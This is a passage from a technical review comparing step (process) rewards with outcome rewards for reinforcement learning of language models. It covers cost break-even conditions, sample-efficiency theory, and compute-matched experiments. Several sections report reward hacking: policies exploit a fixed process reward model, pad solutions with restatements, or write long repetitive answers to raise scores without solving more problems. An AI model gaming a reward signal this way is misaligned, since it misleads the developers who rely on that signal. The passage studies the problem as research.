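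**Continuations** need no separate scorer, but they add generation, which is already the slowest stage. For example, an update with Singh and colleagues' step reward took about four times the GPU time of an outcome-only update. Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with VinePPO, which samples continuations to estimate the value of each partial solution. Over 96 updates of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, VinePPO took 13.94 hours and reached 18.4% accuracy, while PRIME took 1.22 hours and reached 18.8%. Cui and colleagues developed PRIME and ran both methods themselves, but an 11-fold difference in time is too large to depend much on how carefully each method was tuned.

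### When the extra cost pays for itself

A slower update can still save money if the policy needs fewer of them. Suppose outcome-only training reaches a target accuracy after *n* updates that cost *c* each, for a total of *B* = *nc*. With step rewards, each update costs *o* times as much, but the policy needs *s* times fewer updates. Building the scorer costs *F*. The total is then

$$F + \frac{n}{s}\,oc = F + \frac{o}{s}B$$

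Dividing by *B* gives the break-even condition. Step rewards are cheaper when

$$\frac{o}{s}+\frac{F}{B}<1$$

All the costs must be in the same unit, such as dollars or GPU-hours.

A company whose outcome-only run costs $200,000 might spend $20,000 on machine labels and train a fixed process reward model. If the model makes each update 10% more expensive but the policy needs only two-thirds as many updates, the updates cost about $147,000. With the labels, the company pays about $167,000, or 83% of the outcome-only cost, and saves about $33,000.

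Suppose the company spends the $20,000 on a judge instead, which makes each update 40% more expensive. The number of updates again falls by a factor of 1.5, but the left side is now 1.4/1.5 + 0.1, or about 1.03. The company pays about $207,000 and loses about $7,000.

The same judge would save money if the outcome-only run cost more than $300,000, because the $20,000 would be a smaller share of the budget. But a longer run only helps if *o* is less than *s*. If each update costs twice as much and the policy needs only 1.5 times fewer updates, step rewards cost more than outcome rewards at any scale.

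PRIME does well by this measure. It needed 40% as many updates as the outcome-only method to reach the same training reward, so *s* is 2.5. Its PRM starts from an existing model, so *F* is close to zero. The left side is 1.28/2.5, or 0.51, which agrees with Cui and colleagues' conclusion that PRIME trains about twice as fast.

The estimate of *s* is less certain than the timings. After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the outcome-only method averaged 36.9%. But PRIME had already scored 36.8% after 80 updates, then 36.5% after 160. PRIME therefore matched the outcome-only method's final score in a third of the updates if the 0.1-point gap at 80 updates is ignored, and in more than two thirds if it isn't. With *s* at 1.5, the left side would be 0.85, and the saving would be 15% instead of about half.

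Cui and colleagues found a smaller saving in another experiment, where they applied PRIME to DeepScaleR, an existing recipe for training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. PRIME reached comparable training accuracy in 330 updates instead of 1,040, and used 447 GPU-hours instead of roughly 600. They put its overhead at only 18% here, because generating long solutions took up more of each update's time. With that overhead and a third of the updates, PRIME should have saved over 60% of the GPU time, but the reported saving is about 25%. The two runs used different GPUs, and Cui and colleagues read DeepScaleR's training curve off a published figure, so this is weak evidence for the size of the gain. PRIME's model also scored slightly lower on a competition mathematics test (32.1% compared with 33.9%).

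Chen and colleagues' method comes closer to breaking even on time. In separate runs, it reached 90% success in 120 updates, while the baseline took 145, which makes *s* about 1.21. With *o* at 1.13, the left side is 0.94 before counting the judge's fees. The timings are too rough to show whether this small saving is real.

The condition also applies only if both methods can reach the target. If outcome-only training levels off below it, there is no *B* to compare with, and the developer has to decide what the extra accuracy is worth.

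### Keeping the scorer accurate

As the policy changes, a fixed process reward model can become less accurate, and the policy can exploit its mistakes to earn more reward without solving more problems.

Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy only on the product of a PRM's step scores. It scored 31.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% for ordinary GRPO, and 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8%. Using the PRM only on problems where every rollout was wrong brought these scores back to 71.0% and 39.6%. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the PRM alone lost hardly any accuracy, but that run changed only a small set of added weights, which may have left the policy less room to exploit the PRM.

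A second PRM can help detect this kind of exploitation. On a set of hard problems, the exploiting policy got an average score of 0.51 from the PRM used to train it but only 0.03 from another PRM, and fewer than 2% of its answers were correct. Wrong solutions with high scores also tended to have more words and steps, so exploitation can increase the compute needed for generation as well as lower accuracy.

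How an algorithm adds up step scores can make the problem worse. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how summing a PRM's future rewards also accumulates its errors, so the policy learns to produce steps that the PRM scores too highly. For example, if a PRM gives 0.9 to a harmless restatement of the question, a policy rewarded with the sum can gain 9 points by writing ten restatements.

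Cui and colleagues compared a fixed implicit PRM with ones they kept updating. The fixed PRM was initially good at telling correct rollouts from wrong ones but got worse as the policy changed, while the updated PRMs improved. Training a PRM on 500,000 extra solutions first added to *F* but led to worse results than starting from the policy's own initial model, even when both PRMs kept learning. Cui and colleagues suspect that the extra solutions, which came from other models, were too different from the policy's own.

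Refreshing a PRM with new step labels costs more. If a developer spends *R* on a refresh every *k* updates, *o* rises by *R*/(*kc*). At $2 per GPU-hour, an outcome-only update in Cui and colleagues' setup costs about $2.36, so 100 updates cost $236. Suppose the developer labels 1,000 new rollouts over that period, which is about 1% of those generated. At the prices assumed earlier, the possible sources of labels compare as follows:

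| Source of new labels | Cost of labelling 1,000 rollouts | Increase in *o* |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations, at 7 cents per solution | $70 | 0.3 |
| People, at $4 per solution | $4,000 | 17 |

Neither figure includes the computation to retrain the PRM. Continuation labels for 1% of the rollouts would cost about as much as PRIME's PRM updates on the rollouts it keeps. Human labels would make a run of this size about 18 times as expensive. They would add a smaller share to the cost of a larger run, where each update costs hundreds of dollars, provided that keeping the PRM accurate didn't require more labels.

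A better initial PRM might need fewer refreshes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge a PRM by the policy it produces. Its training method, PRISM, trains the PRM to rank better steps above worse ones and creates difficult wrong examples without new human labels. Using this method moves some of the cost from *o* to *F*.

### DeepSeek-R1's objections and later answers

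The DeepSeek-R1 paper, published in January 2025, gives three reasons for setting process reward models (PRMs) aside. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since machine labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a policy learns to exploit a PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more resources and complicates training. The paper reports that PRMs help to choose among finished solutions, but that the benefit is too small to justify the extra computation during large-scale reinforcement learning.

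Cui and colleagues designed PRIME to avoid similar obstacles. PRIME scores tokens, so nobody has to divide a solution into steps. Its PRM learns from final answers that a program has already checked, so updating it requires no new labels.

PRIME avoids having to judge whether each step is correct, but implicit PRMs are still poor at locating errors. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a related weakness: an implicit PRM learns to score whole solutions but then has to score unfinished ones. PRIME also depends on reliable outcome labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which adapts the idea to agents by comparing pairs of runs, states that PRIME works only when outcomes are either right or wrong. That may be too strict, since Cui and colleagues used the share of passed tests as the outcome reward for code.

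Chen and colleagues define each action in ALFWorld as a step, and the judge only has to identify which subgoals that action affected. This is much easier than judging an arbitrary line of reasoning, but it requires tasks with identifiable subgoals.

*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses no scorer. It measures how strongly each token in a rollout affects the policy's probability of writing its final answer, then gives influential tokens a larger share of the advantage. This takes one extra forward and backward pass through the policy. In Cui and colleagues' setup, that would add at most about 30% to an update, roughly as much as PRIME adds. Across five models, GRAIL raised average accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over GRPO. It worked best when applied only to wrong rollouts, where influential tokens are more likely to mark the mistake.

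For tasks with checkable answers, these methods greatly weaken DeepSeek's objection about retraining. It is still unclear whether step rewards would have been worth the extra compute for R1 itself. Cui and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and ran their main experiments on eight GPUs, while R1-Zero trained on 512. At R1-Zero's scale, an 18% overhead would have added about 18,000 GPU-hours, unless the policy had needed fewer updates.

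## Whether step rewards reduce the number of samples needed

PRIME's runs suggested that step rewards can cut the number of updates a policy needs by a factor of 1.5 to 3. In theory, the savings can range from almost nothing to exponentially large, depending on the assumptions. The best-known experimental figure, a factor of 5 to 6, excludes most of the samples used to produce it.

### How much a step label could save

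Suppose a policy solves ten-step problems, gets each step right 90% of the time, and fails whenever any step is wrong. It writes the fourth step using method A half the time and method B the other half. A is right 95% of the time and B 85%. Training has to identify A as the better method.

With step labels, the learner compares 95% with 85%. With outcomes, it compares the success rates of whole solutions, which also depend on the other nine steps. These rates are 36.8% with A and 32.9% with B, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3.9. The number of samples needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gap. The ratio between the two kinds of feedback is therefore

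$$\frac{0.227/0.0387^2}{0.09/0.10^2} \approx 17$$

Outcome feedback needs about 17 times as many rollouts here. The ratio is about 6 for five-step problems and 65 for twenty-step ones.

This calculation favours step labels because it assumes that the labels are always right, that every wrong step makes the final answer wrong, and that the learner treats the other nine steps as noise. A learner that estimates the value of all the steps together might learn much more from the same outcomes.

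### Recovering step rewards from outcomes

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) analyses learning from a dataset of *N* solutions, each with *H* steps, that a fixed policy has already produced. At every step the policy is in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and earns a reward. The dataset records the reward for each step under process supervision, but only the total reward for each solution under outcome supervision.

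Their method converts the second kind of data into the first:

1. Split the dataset in half.
2. On the first half, find the reward function whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals, by least squares.
3. Use that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Train on the result with any algorithm that expects step rewards.

If two solutions differ only in their second step, and one earns 3 points in total and the other 2, the learner can attribute the difference to that step. But if two steps always occur together, the learner can't determine each step's reward from the totals. Rewards of +5 and −5 would fit the data as well as 0 and 0. This ambiguity does harm only if a new policy takes one of the steps without the other.

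The theorem therefore needs a coverage condition. Let *C* be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often a new policy π reaches them and how often the old policy did. The learned rewards then predict π's expected total with an error of at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same state. If the learned rewards were badly wrong before that state and wrong in the opposite direction after it, the errors would cancel in some solutions but not in all of them, because the data combine many beginnings with many endings. A reward function that fits the totals well must therefore get the partial sums nearly right too.

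Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, *H*. Those factors can be large. To hold the bound fixed as solutions get longer, the amount of data, *N*, must grow as *H*³, so doubling the number of steps takes 8 times the data, and going from 10 steps to 100 takes 1,000 times. These figures come from an upper bound, not measurements, and a better proof or algorithm might lower them. The *H*³ growth also can't all be attributed to losing the step rewards, since algorithms that use them can also need more data for longer tasks.

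For language models, the theorem's guarantee can become too weak to use because it depends on *C*, which can be very large. A language model's state is all the text so far, so two solutions share a state only if they begin identically. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each step of some ten-step solution, *C* is at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for models treated token by token, covering the states amounts to covering whole solutions. Guarantees for process supervision also depend on *C* and can become too weak for the same reason, so process and outcome supervision remain comparable.

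The theorem's step rewards must also add up to the outcome. When a program checks the final answer, the only reward comes at the end, so process data in the theorem's sense contain the same information as outcome data. Human step labels add information by marking errors in the trace that an answer check misses, so the theorem can't show that these labels are redundant.

### Where outcomes alone need far more data

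Reinforcement learning for language models usually collects new rollouts during training, which the fixed-dataset theorem doesn't cover. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm learns from outcomes alone and gets within ε of the best policy after about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is a related coverage measure and *d* describes the complexity of the functions to be learned. This is within a factor of about *H* of the bound for a known algorithm that receives every step reward. For twenty-step problems, the two guarantees differ by a factor of about 20, which is large for a developer even though the two are considered almost equivalent in the theory.

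Chen, Jia and colleagues show that the simple conversion can fail in this setting. If a learner first fits step rewards to the outcomes and then explores using those rewards, a wrong fit can keep it in regions where it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. In the worst case, no number of rollouts is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the value of each state together.

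They also construct a family of two-step problems in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more rollouts than learning from step rewards. The learner knows exactly how actions lead from one state to the next, but not the reward function, which has *d* unknown parameters. With step rewards, about *d*²/ε² rollouts are enough. With outcomes alone, the number needed grows at least as fast as $e^{cd}$ for some constant *c*.

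There are only two steps, so length can't be the cause. The outcome version is as hard as a known problem in which the reward stays flat unless an action points close to a hidden direction. The number of directions to try grows exponentially with *d*. Step rewards let an algorithm use structure in the reward function that is hidden in the total reward. The earlier positive result presumably still holds for these problems, but the coverage factor is too large for it to be useful. This is a worst-case construction, so it doesn't show how often mathematics or programming tasks behave this way.

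Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims a smaller gap for training a verifier to judge whether a solution is correct. For solutions of *n* steps, outcome labels should require about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples as step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. Guo argues that with only outcome labels, the learner has to find which of the *n* steps is faulty.

The thesis's bounds don't support this ratio. With $T$ examples, the error is at most $d\,n\ln(T/n)/T$ for step labels and at least $d\,n\ln(T)/T$ for outcome labels. For $T = 100{,}000$ examples and $n = 20$ steps, the outcome bound is only 1.35 times the step bound. Guo also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH, where the solutions averaged 14.3 steps. This measurement is better evidence than the theorem, but like OpenAI's comparison, it concerns reward models rather than trained policies.

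### Why a policy's own advantages add nothing on average

Many machine-made step rewards estimate the advantage of a step, meaning how much the step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the chance that policy π succeeds from a partial solution *s*, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for its chance after adding step *a*. The advantage is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose that after the baker's first line, the policy subtracts correctly 75% of the time. It reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a correct subtraction and never after a wrong one. Its chance of success before the subtraction is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the correct subtraction has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 and the wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

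Outcome training produces the same numbers on average. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and credit is the reward minus its expected value of 0.6, a successful rollout gets +0.4 and a failed one gets −0.6. Rollouts with the correct subtraction succeed 80% of the time, so their average credit is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.2. Rollouts with the wrong subtraction always fail, so they get −0.6.

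For a basic policy-gradient algorithm, this holds at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \nabla\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\,R\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \nabla\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\,A^\pi(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

Averaging the final reward *R* over everything that could follow a step gives $Q^\pi$. Subtracting $V^\pi$ does not change the expected update, because the probabilities of all possible next steps sum to 1 and an equal push on all of them cancels out. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) notes more generally that subtracting any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the gradient unbiased. Adding α times the policy's own advantages to the outcome reward therefore multiplies the expected update by 1 + α without changing its direction. This equality is only approximate for GRPO, which also rescales rewards within each group.

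The remaining benefit is less noise. In the example, a correct subtraction gets −0.6 whenever a later line goes wrong, while an accurate advantage gives it +0.2 every time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with continuations from the policy itself, Singh and colleagues estimated how much one small update should raise accuracy, given its noise. By this measure, the step reward was 1.56 times as efficient per update as outcome-only GRPO. After the same number of updates, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher with the step reward.

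Even this modest gain depended on the training setup. In another experiment with the same model, Singh and colleagues gave the step reward a low weight and found accuracy within 3 points of outcome-only training over 14 paired runs. A high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, although the step reward still pointed in the right direction throughout training. More continuations probably wouldn't have helped much, because random variation among them accounted for only 4% of the average squared size of the update.

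A larger saving needs something beyond better estimates of the policy's own chances of success, such as information from outside the policy. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gets its step rewards from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and reports that combining them with outcome rewards worked better than using either alone. Giving partly correct steps the same penalty as wrong ones improved results on the MiniF2F benchmark but worsened them on ProofNet.

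### Measuring progress with another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure advantages under a second policy, μ, which they call the prover. A step earns credit if it makes the prover more likely to reach the right answer. They train a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict this progress and reward each step with

$$Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s_h,a_h)$$

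The outcome reward supplies the first term, and the PAV supplies the second.

Rewarding progress removes the incentive to pad a solution with harmless restatements, because a restatement leaves the prover's chance of success unchanged and so earns nothing. Setlur and colleagues found that policies trained on strong provers' success rates, rather than on progress, learned to do little except rephrase the question.

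Jia and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises the sum of any prover's advantages also maximises the original reward, whereas maximising the sum of the prover's chances of success can produce a much worse policy. In a written solution, each advantage is the change in the prover's chance of success, so the advantages add up to the final reward minus the prover's initial chance. That initial chance is the same for every solution to the problem, so maximising the sum also maximises the final reward.

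If every step received credit for all the progress after it, the prover's contribution would cancel in the same sum, and the average update would again match outcome training. Setlur and colleagues instead give each step credit only for its own immediate progress. This lets the prover influence the policy, but the guarantee from Jia and colleagues no longer applies directly. A prover that assigns high value to the wrong steps can push the policy toward them.

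A very weak prover gives no useful signal because it fails after good and bad steps alike. A very strong one can succeed after almost any step, even a mistake, so the progress it measures is also close to zero. One way to adjust the prover's strength is to sample *K* attempts from the policy and keep a correct one if any is correct. If the policy succeeds with probability *Q*, this best-of-*K* prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. The table shows a step that raises the policy's chance of success from 10% to 20%.

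| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Best of 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| Best of 32 | 96.6% | 99.9% | 3 points |

If the step instead raised the policy's chance of success from 80% to 90%, the best-of-4 prover's chance would rise by only 0.15 percentage points. This prover adds no information beyond the policy's own success rates. It helps by giving more weight to progress from difficult positions, so a prover doesn't strictly need outside information to be useful.

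Setlur and colleagues derive two conditions for a useful prover. It must clearly distinguish between the steps the policy might take, and its ranking of those steps must not conflict too much with the policy's own advantages. Neither condition requires the prover to be stronger than the policy.

The first test used a toy task in which a small network had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden pattern. A single number set the prover's strength, and its advantages were computed almost exactly. A prover of strength 10 brought a policy that started at strength 5 to full accuracy in 350 updates, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped.

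Searches over partial solutions to MATH problems showed a similar pattern. For Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma gained more with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with a prover its own size.

### What the 5-to-6-times figure counts

To train a PAV, Setlur and colleagues use soft labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, with 20 continuations from each labelled point. They concentrate on points up to the "first pit", their term for the first step in an initially promising but wrong solution after which the estimated chance of success falls to zero. They got better results from more varied solutions when the sampling budget was small, and from more continuations per point when it was large.

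A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was fine-tuned on over 300,000 partial solutions with estimated success rates for each base policy. A step's progress is the change in the model's predicted success rate from before the step to after it.

They then used PAVs to train Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Both policies ended with accuracy more than 7 percentage points higher than policies trained on outcome rewards alone. The 2-billion-parameter policy reached the outcome-trained policy's accuracy about 6 times faster, and the paper reports an overall 5 to 6 times gain in sample efficiency. Of the two provers they tried, the 2-billion-parameter model worked better for both policies, although both policies soon became stronger than that prover.

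Even when the 2-billion-parameter policy could make up to 128 attempts per problem, the PAV-trained version solved over 7 percentage points more problems than the outcome-trained one. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained policy did worse than it had before reinforcement learning, possibly because its answers had become less varied.

The speed comparison uses curves plotted against training iterations. It therefore appears to leave out the continuations used to train the PAV, and there were far more of these than there were training rollouts:

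| Sampling | 2-billion-parameter policy | 9-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training iterations | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Rollouts, at 32 per iteration | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| Continuations for the PAV, at 20 per partial solution | At least 6 million | At least 6 million |

The rollout counts assume that the reported batch size of 32 means 32 rollouts. If continuations average half the length of a full solution, as in the earlier labelling estimate, 6 million continuations are equivalent to about 3 million rollouts. That is more than 9 times the number in the whole outcome-only run for the smaller policy, so the one-off term *F*/*B* in the earlier break-even condition would alone be about 9 if cost were measured in rollouts. A sixfold speedup would save that run about 267,000 rollouts, so a developer would have to reuse the PAV in about 11 such runs to make up for the sampling.

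A much larger run would change this result. With 30 million rollouts, the PAV's continuations would add only about 10%, and even a twofold speedup would save far more than that. But the PAV might then need fresh data as the policy changed. The PAV runs also finished 7 points more accurate, a level the outcome-only runs never reached, so a developer who needs that accuracy may accept more sampling.

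The source of the speedup is hard to determine. The smaller policy began as a further-trained version of its best prover, so the prover's advantages were probably close to the policy's own at first. Some of the early gain may come from the noise reduction described above rather than from using a different model. The baseline used REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm, with a learned value model, so the speedup over GRPO could be larger or smaller.

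### Later tests of step rewards

Later studies change the method or the model, so they don't directly replicate the Gemma result. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates the current policy's success rate from continuations instead of using a trained verifier, then converts that rate into a best-of-*N* prover's success rate with the formula above. This avoids a verifier's prediction errors and keeps the prover up to date, but it requires generating continuations throughout training.

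*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) adapts the idea in a similar way, using a best-of-4 version of the initial policy as the prover and estimating its progress from rollouts. This can't help on a problem that the initial policy never solves, because four attempts would also fail and every advantage would be zero. A prover with different abilities might still provide a signal.

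*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also reports better sample efficiency than outcome-only GRPO when training Qwen3-8B on MATH, averaged over three runs. The method uses a language model's assessment of progress as a dense reward. The paper defines sample efficiency as a ratio of training steps, which again leaves out the verifier's computation.

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) derives step rewards from outcomes the learner has already seen. Its method rewards states that led to success and penalises those that led to failure. It keeps the original outcome reward and provably preserves the best policy. The paper reports significant gains in sample efficiency with no loss in final performance. This fits Jia and colleagues' argument that outcome data can contain much of the necessary information, and that algorithms may just use it badly.

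Other step rewards have made training worse. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested a common method that adds the average of a PRM's step scores to the outcome reward, and found that it did worse than ordinary GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B. In one training run, the policy also learned to raise its average score by writing long, repetitive solutions. The paper's own method filters rollouts by whether their PRM step scores are consistent with the outcome. It beat GRPO by 1.8% on the same Llama model, and two Qwen models learned faster and reached higher final accuracy with it than with GRPO.

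## Training results when compute is matched

A step reward can reduce the number of updates a policy needs but still increase total compute, because each update uses more. Researchers therefore have to compare policies trained with and without it, using the same amount of compute. Singh and colleagues did this for Monte Carlo step rewards and several variants, and none clearly beat outcome-only GRPO at equal GPU time. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) had reported in *VinePPO* that estimating credit from continuations made training up to three times faster. They measured this speedup against PPO, though, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

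### How the comparison worked

Singh and colleagues carried out 1,668 training runs on four Qwen and two Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tested step rewards only on the Qwen models. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 562 of the harder MATH problems, all with numeric answers. At each update, the model generated eight solutions to each of eight problems, with up to 380 tokens per solution.

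To compute the step reward, they cut each rollout into six segments at five fixed positions and sampled four continuations from each cut. They used the share of continuations that reached the right answer to estimate the policy's chance of success at that point. A segment's credit was the change in this share from its start to its end. If two of four continuations succeeded before a segment and three of four after it, every token in the segment got +0.25 on top of the rollout's usual GRPO advantage.

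Each run had a token budget, which counted every generated token, including the continuations, and a GPU-hour budget, which counted training but not evaluation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the token budget was 12.25 million, enough for about 50 updates with the step reward. Accuracy was the share of correct answers among eight solutions to each of 200 test problems.

The researchers preregistered the studies by writing down their hypotheses and main comparisons in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable comparison afterwards. They kept the plans in the project's own files instead of a public registry, so outsiders have to trust the file dates. They added some of the comparisons below later as exploratory analyses, including most of those at equal GPU time.

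### The ranking reverses

The step reward came out ahead only when the researchers ignored its cost.

| What both methods had equal amounts of | Outcome-only updates | Step-reward updates | Step reward's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 50 | 50 | +1.5 points |
| Generated tokens (12.25 million) | 584 | 50 | −14.3 points |
| GPU time (0.14 hours) | About 190 | 50 | −7.8 points |

The last row compares both methods at the point where the step-reward run has used up its tokens. Outcome-only training has completed only about a third of its full run by then, but it is already well ahead. This comparison uses twelve new seeds (random starting points for a run), and the step reward did worse on every one. On the same seeds, the step reward trailed by 14.9 points at equal tokens and led by 1.0 point, instead of 1.5, at equal updates.

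With token counts matched, the step reward also scored 8 to 10 points lower on three Qwen3 models and 9.8 points lower on GSM8K, with three seeds each.

The 380-token limit accounts for much of the step-reward policy's 14.3-point deficit. The limit cut off 73% of the untrained model's solutions, so a policy could improve a lot just by learning to finish in time, and the outcome-only policy had twelve times as many updates in which to learn this. By the end of training, the limit cut off 22% of the outcome-only policy's solutions and 67% of the step-reward policy's. With a 768-token limit, the step-reward policy still scored lower at equal tokens, but the deficit shrank to 6.6 points. The 14.3-point figure is therefore a poor guide to how large the deficit would be in other settings.

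### Why tokens and GPU time disagree

The reported 91% share of tokens in continuations follows from the design. Each rollout is cut at five points, and four continuations from each cut make 20 per rollout. If the cuts are evenly spaced, each continuation is half a solution long on average, so the 20 together contain about ten solutions' worth of text. The rollout itself adds one more, so continuations account for about ten of every eleven tokens.

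These tokens are cheap, though. The same 12.25 million tokens took 0.43 GPU-hours with outcome-only training and 0.14 with the step reward. The timings for each stage explain the difference:

| Stage | Outcome-only | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 604 s | 53 s |
| Generating and scoring continuations | 0 s | 357 s |
| Updating the policy | 940 s | 80 s |
| Total, including small overheads | 1,552 s | 491 s |

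By these figures, a million rollout tokens take about 49 seconds to generate and 77 seconds to train on, or 126 seconds in total. A million continuation tokens take about 32 seconds, or about a quarter as much GPU time, because the software generates them in large batches and the policy never trains on them.

A token budget therefore overstates the cost of this step reward for anyone who pays for GPUs by the hour, but not by enough to change which method wins. An update with the step reward still took 9.8 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for an outcome-only update.

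### Fewer continuations

Sampling fewer continuations is the obvious way to save compute. Singh and colleagues had found that random variation among the four continuations from each cut added little noise to an update, so one or two should work almost as well as four. They tested this on the twelve new seeds.

| Continuations from each cut | Share of all tokens | Updates | Lead at equal updates | Lead at equal tokens | Lead at equal GPU time |
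|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

With one continuation from each cut, the policy got over three times as many updates from the same tokens, and each update was about as useful as before. That removed more than half of the deficit at equal tokens and nearly three quarters at equal GPU time. Using even fewer tokens per update would require fewer cuts, which the study didn't test.

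Choosing better places to divide a solution into segments might also help. In MATH solutions, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success, so continuations sampled around those steps provide little information. *Segment Policy Optimization* describes a way to avoid some of this waste. For short solutions, its method ends a segment once it contains a set number of tokens that the policy considered unlikely, because the chance of success is more likely to change at those tokens. The paper reports accuracy 6 to 12 percentage points higher on GSM8K than with PPO or GRPO.

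### Using each sample more than once

Generating a rollout and its continuations takes a lot of compute, so a developer may want to train on them several times. In a small pilot with three seeds, Singh and colleagues took four optimiser steps on each batch instead of one. At equal tokens, this raised the step-reward policy's accuracy from 26.0% to 33.7% but lowered the outcome-only policy's from 40.8% to 34.9%. The extra updates helped step-reward training because it had too few. Outcome-only training already had hundreds, and repeating each batch probably pushed the policy too far on old data. The step-reward policy's 33.7% was still well below the 40.8% that outcome-only training reached with one step per batch.

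Another option is to train on the continuations. SPO-tree, the version of *Segment Policy Optimization* for longer solutions, arranges all the samples in a tree. In its main setting, the policy writes six openings for a solution to each problem, extends each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, giving 216 complete solutions. SPO-tree uses the results of these solutions to estimate the chance of success at every earlier branching point. A segment's credit is its estimated chance of success minus the average for the other segments that start from the same point.

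Sharing the openings saves tokens. If the three levels are equally long, the tree contains 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 segments, each a third of a solution. That is as much text as 86 solutions, compared with 216 if the policy wrote each solution separately. The policy also trains on segments throughout the tree, including those sampled to estimate success.

*Segment Policy Optimization* reports that SPO-tree improved accuracy on MATH500 by 7 to 11 points over GRPO under token limits of about 2,000 and 4,000. The experiment used a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that tends to write long solutions, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner, as with the 380-token limit above. TreeRL, a related method, branches where the policy is least certain about the next token and trains on every path through the tree. The TreeRL experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and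 solutions of up to 8,192 tokens.

Singh and colleagues adapted this idea by training on two continuations from each cut. In a gradient measurement, the method was 3.7 times as efficient as outcome-only GRPO per update but only 0.64 times as efficient per generated token, an early sign that it might not be worthwhile. Updates were also slow because the policy had to process every continuation together with the problem and the text before the cut. SPO-tree avoids much of this repetition by training on each shared segment only once, so the poor training results below may not apply to it.

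### A learned critic and a ready-made PRM

A critic is a model that predicts the chance of success from a partial solution. Singh and colleagues used a very small one, a linear regression on the policy's internal activations, and refitted it on earlier rollouts at each update. This critic needs no continuations. One version of their method credited each segment with the change in predicted success, and the other subtracted the predicted success from the final reward.

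Over 24 seeds at equal tokens, the version that credited changes ended 0.4 points behind outcome-only GRPO, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The version that subtracted the prediction ended 0.7 points ahead, but it led only at the last evaluation. Computing the activations and fitting the regression added almost a quarter to training time. At equal GPU time, the two versions trailed outcome-only GRPO by 1.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

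The study also includes a three-seed pilot that kept Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Alibaba trained on machine labels, fixed and used its step scores as rewards. Accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for outcome-only training, and the policy stopped marking its final answers in the required format. Adding the outcome reward didn't prevent the collapse. Using the PRM only to adjust the outcome reward for how promising the solution already looked gave about the same accuracy as training without the PRM.

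The collapsed runs failed because of what the policy learned from the PRM's scores. A fixed PRM adds no generated tokens, so extra compute wouldn't have prevented the collapse. Agrawal and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained a policy on a PRM's combined step scores, which rose while the answer checker's scores stayed flat.

### Longer runs at equal GPU time

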